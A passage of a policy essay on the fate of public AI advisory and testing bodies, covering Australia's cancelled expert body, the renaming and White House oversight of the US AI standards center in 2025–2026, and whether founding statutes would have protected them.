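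By February 2025 officials had chosen 12 of 275 applicants for the body, and Husic had asked the 12 for documents, according to papers released to the Senate and described by Information Age. In May Tim Ayres replaced Husic as minister. The 12 heard nothing until August, when an official asked Ayres's office for permission to tell all the applicants that the body would not go ahead. An adviser there allowed a message to the 12 only. The department had spent A$188,337 on the search.

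The public learned of the decision in December 2025, when the department told an opposition senator that the appointments "will not proceed". Ayres's spokesperson said a more dynamic approach had replaced the plan, and officials received a script that referred to the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI". The government pointed to its new AI Safety Institute, which would have A$29.9 million and its own technical staff.

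These reasons have some merit, since an institute can test models, which a part-time council cannot do. But an institute inside the industry department does not replace outsiders who can criticise that department, and the government could have had both. The change of minister and policy explains more, because a government that no longer planned new rules had less need for a body to advise on them. Fraser, a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, writes that work on the guardrails "evaporated" after Husic left. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended pausing that work and passing AI laws only as a last resort.

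The opposition's industry spokesman, Hawke (2025), complained in *LABOR SILENCES BUSINESS AND PANDERS TO UNIONS ON AI* that business no longer had a say. David Pocock, an independent senator, wanted ministers to listen more to independent researchers and civil society. Neither group could legally force the minister to make the appointments.

The government has since become more willing to legislate. In July 2026 it set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to design and legislate a national standard, which will include energy and water requirements for large data centres, according to the department's *Office of AI*. The government has given this work to civil servants and has not revived the advisory body.

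### A new mission for the US center

The US center has never closed, but its mission, leaders and reporting line have changed since 2025. The Commerce Department founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, to carry out tasks from the same Biden order that led to the Homeland Security board. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the institute remained part of NIST. It narrowly escaped cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. It was also left out of that year's AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

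The name in that headline never came into use. Five days later, on 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety" from the name. The title of the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick justified the change by saying that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

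A new name alone is weak evidence that a body's mission has changed. UK AISI also dropped "Safety" from its name in 2025, and ministers relied on it more afterwards. The American center's tasks changed along with its name. According to NIST, the center focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and it assesses the AI systems of rival countries. It must also help guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

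That last task can conflict with testing. If the center published a serious flaw in an American model, the EU's AI Office could cite it as a reason to investigate the developer. The center would then have supplied evidence for the kind of foreign regulation it is supposed to oppose. It has still tested American models, and in June 2026 it helped keep two of Anthropic's offline until the company improved its safeguards.

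The second renaming was less significant. In autumn 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (*Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, Open Magazine, 2026). The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's removal of "Safety" from the name of its AI consortium in May is better evidence of priorities. NIST said the new name reflected wider goals, including AI innovation and adoption (The National, 2026).

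### Directors and reports in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the center. He was out within days, and accounts of his departure differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing his entry formalities. The Washington Post, as summarized in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. It said officials there objected to his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

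If the Post was right, the White House already had the final say over who ran a Commerce Department unit. The objection to Burns was partly an ordinary concern about conflicts of interest, because the center tests Anthropic's models. But the department knew about his past when it chose him, and the dispute also gave the White House a political motive.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the post was still vacant, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running the center along with the rest of NIST. The center therefore had no full-time head to defend its interests.

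The reported order to stop publishing came between these two departures, in early June. The Wall Street Journal linked it to growing national security concerns. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked for publication to continue where possible. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argued that open results help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Budd addressed it to two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios, and only copied in Lutnick. He apparently thought the decision lay with the two officials.

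On 17 July the center published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found a new Chinese model about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. The Associated Press's statement in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. But the administration had good reason to approve a report showing a Chinese competitor half a year behind, so a critical report on a leading American model would be much better evidence that the center can still publish what it finds.

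### Control from the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. That would have been around April, the month Burns lost his job.

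Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an 8 November story carried by ABC News. The center remained part of the Commerce Department.

The critics who fear altered or suppressed findings see this as a loss of independence. The center was never fully independent, since its director always answered to a commerce secretary the president had chosen. But NIST, a scientific institute that has long published its methods and results, separated the testers from the president's advisers. An informal arrangement weakens that protection further, because Congress cannot easily find out who changed a report if no document states who may change it.

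Supporters think the center could become more prominent. The White House made the main decisions about AI in 2026, and Executive Order 14409 gave the center no role. Testers who work near the president's advisers may at least reach them before they act. UK AISI's briefings of the British prime minister are an encouraging example.

So far there is more evidence for the critics. By the time its officials moved closer to the White House, the center had lost a director and been told to stop publishing some results. Its budget and formal role have not grown since. The British example also differs in an important way, because the prime minister published the testers' warning on the day he quoted it. If the White House did the same with a finding that embarrassed an American developer, the supporters' reading would be much more convincing.

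### Would a statute have helped?

None of these bodies had an act of its own. If each had been created by statute, the results might have been:

| Body | Actual legal basis | Probable effect of a statute |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Council | Ministers' decision | The council would have stood empty until ministers refilled it or Parliament abolished it |
| CDEI | Ministers' decision | Closure would have needed a public vote, and the centre might have had powers over public bodies |
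| Homeland Security board | Executive order | Its members would still have lost their seats in January 2025, but the secretary could not have abolished it in March |
| Australia's advisory body | Budget item | Ayres would have had to make appointments, openly delay them or ask Parliament to change the law |
| US center | Commerce Department decision | Lutnick could not have rewritten tasks fixed in law, but control could still have moved to the White House |

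The CDEI would probably have gained most from a basis in statute, because ministers were able to close its board by editing a web page. A government with a Commons majority can repeal an act, but it has to defend the repeal in public. The coalition government planned in 2010 to abolish the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority and gave up three years later.

For the other bodies, a statute would more likely have delayed the loss or left an empty institution behind. Lewis found that a statute roughly halved an agency's yearly risk of ending. The finding does not cover purely advisory bodies, but it gives an idea of the delay. If the risk is 10% a year without a statute, half of such agencies are gone in under seven years. With a statute, the risk falls to 5% and it takes about 14 years.

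A law that protects an institution may not protect its members. American law requires a National Science Board to oversee the National Science Foundation, a large public funder of research, and gives board members six-year terms. In April 2026 members received an email saying their positions were "terminated, effective immediately", according to *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). When AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026) reported the dismissals, the White House had not formally announced or explained them, and the board's website still advertised its next meeting. The health secretary had dismissed all the members of the vaccine committee, ACIP, in much the same way a year earlier.

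Legislators can write more specific protections. A clause that keeps members in office until their successors arrive would have kept the AI Council from quietly expiring. A deadline for filling vacancies would have put pressure on Ayres if the law had also let someone sue when he missed it. Limits on dismissal are less reliable in the United States, where the Supreme Court has widened the president's power to remove officials whom Congress tried to protect.

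The most useful clause Congress could write for the US center would require it to publish every completed evaluation within a set time, unless a named official certified in writing why a result must stay secret and sent the full version to the responsible committees. Under such a clause, the June order would have left a signed record. The clause would work less well against informal control, because a White House official could still ask the testers to drop a question before the evaluation begins.
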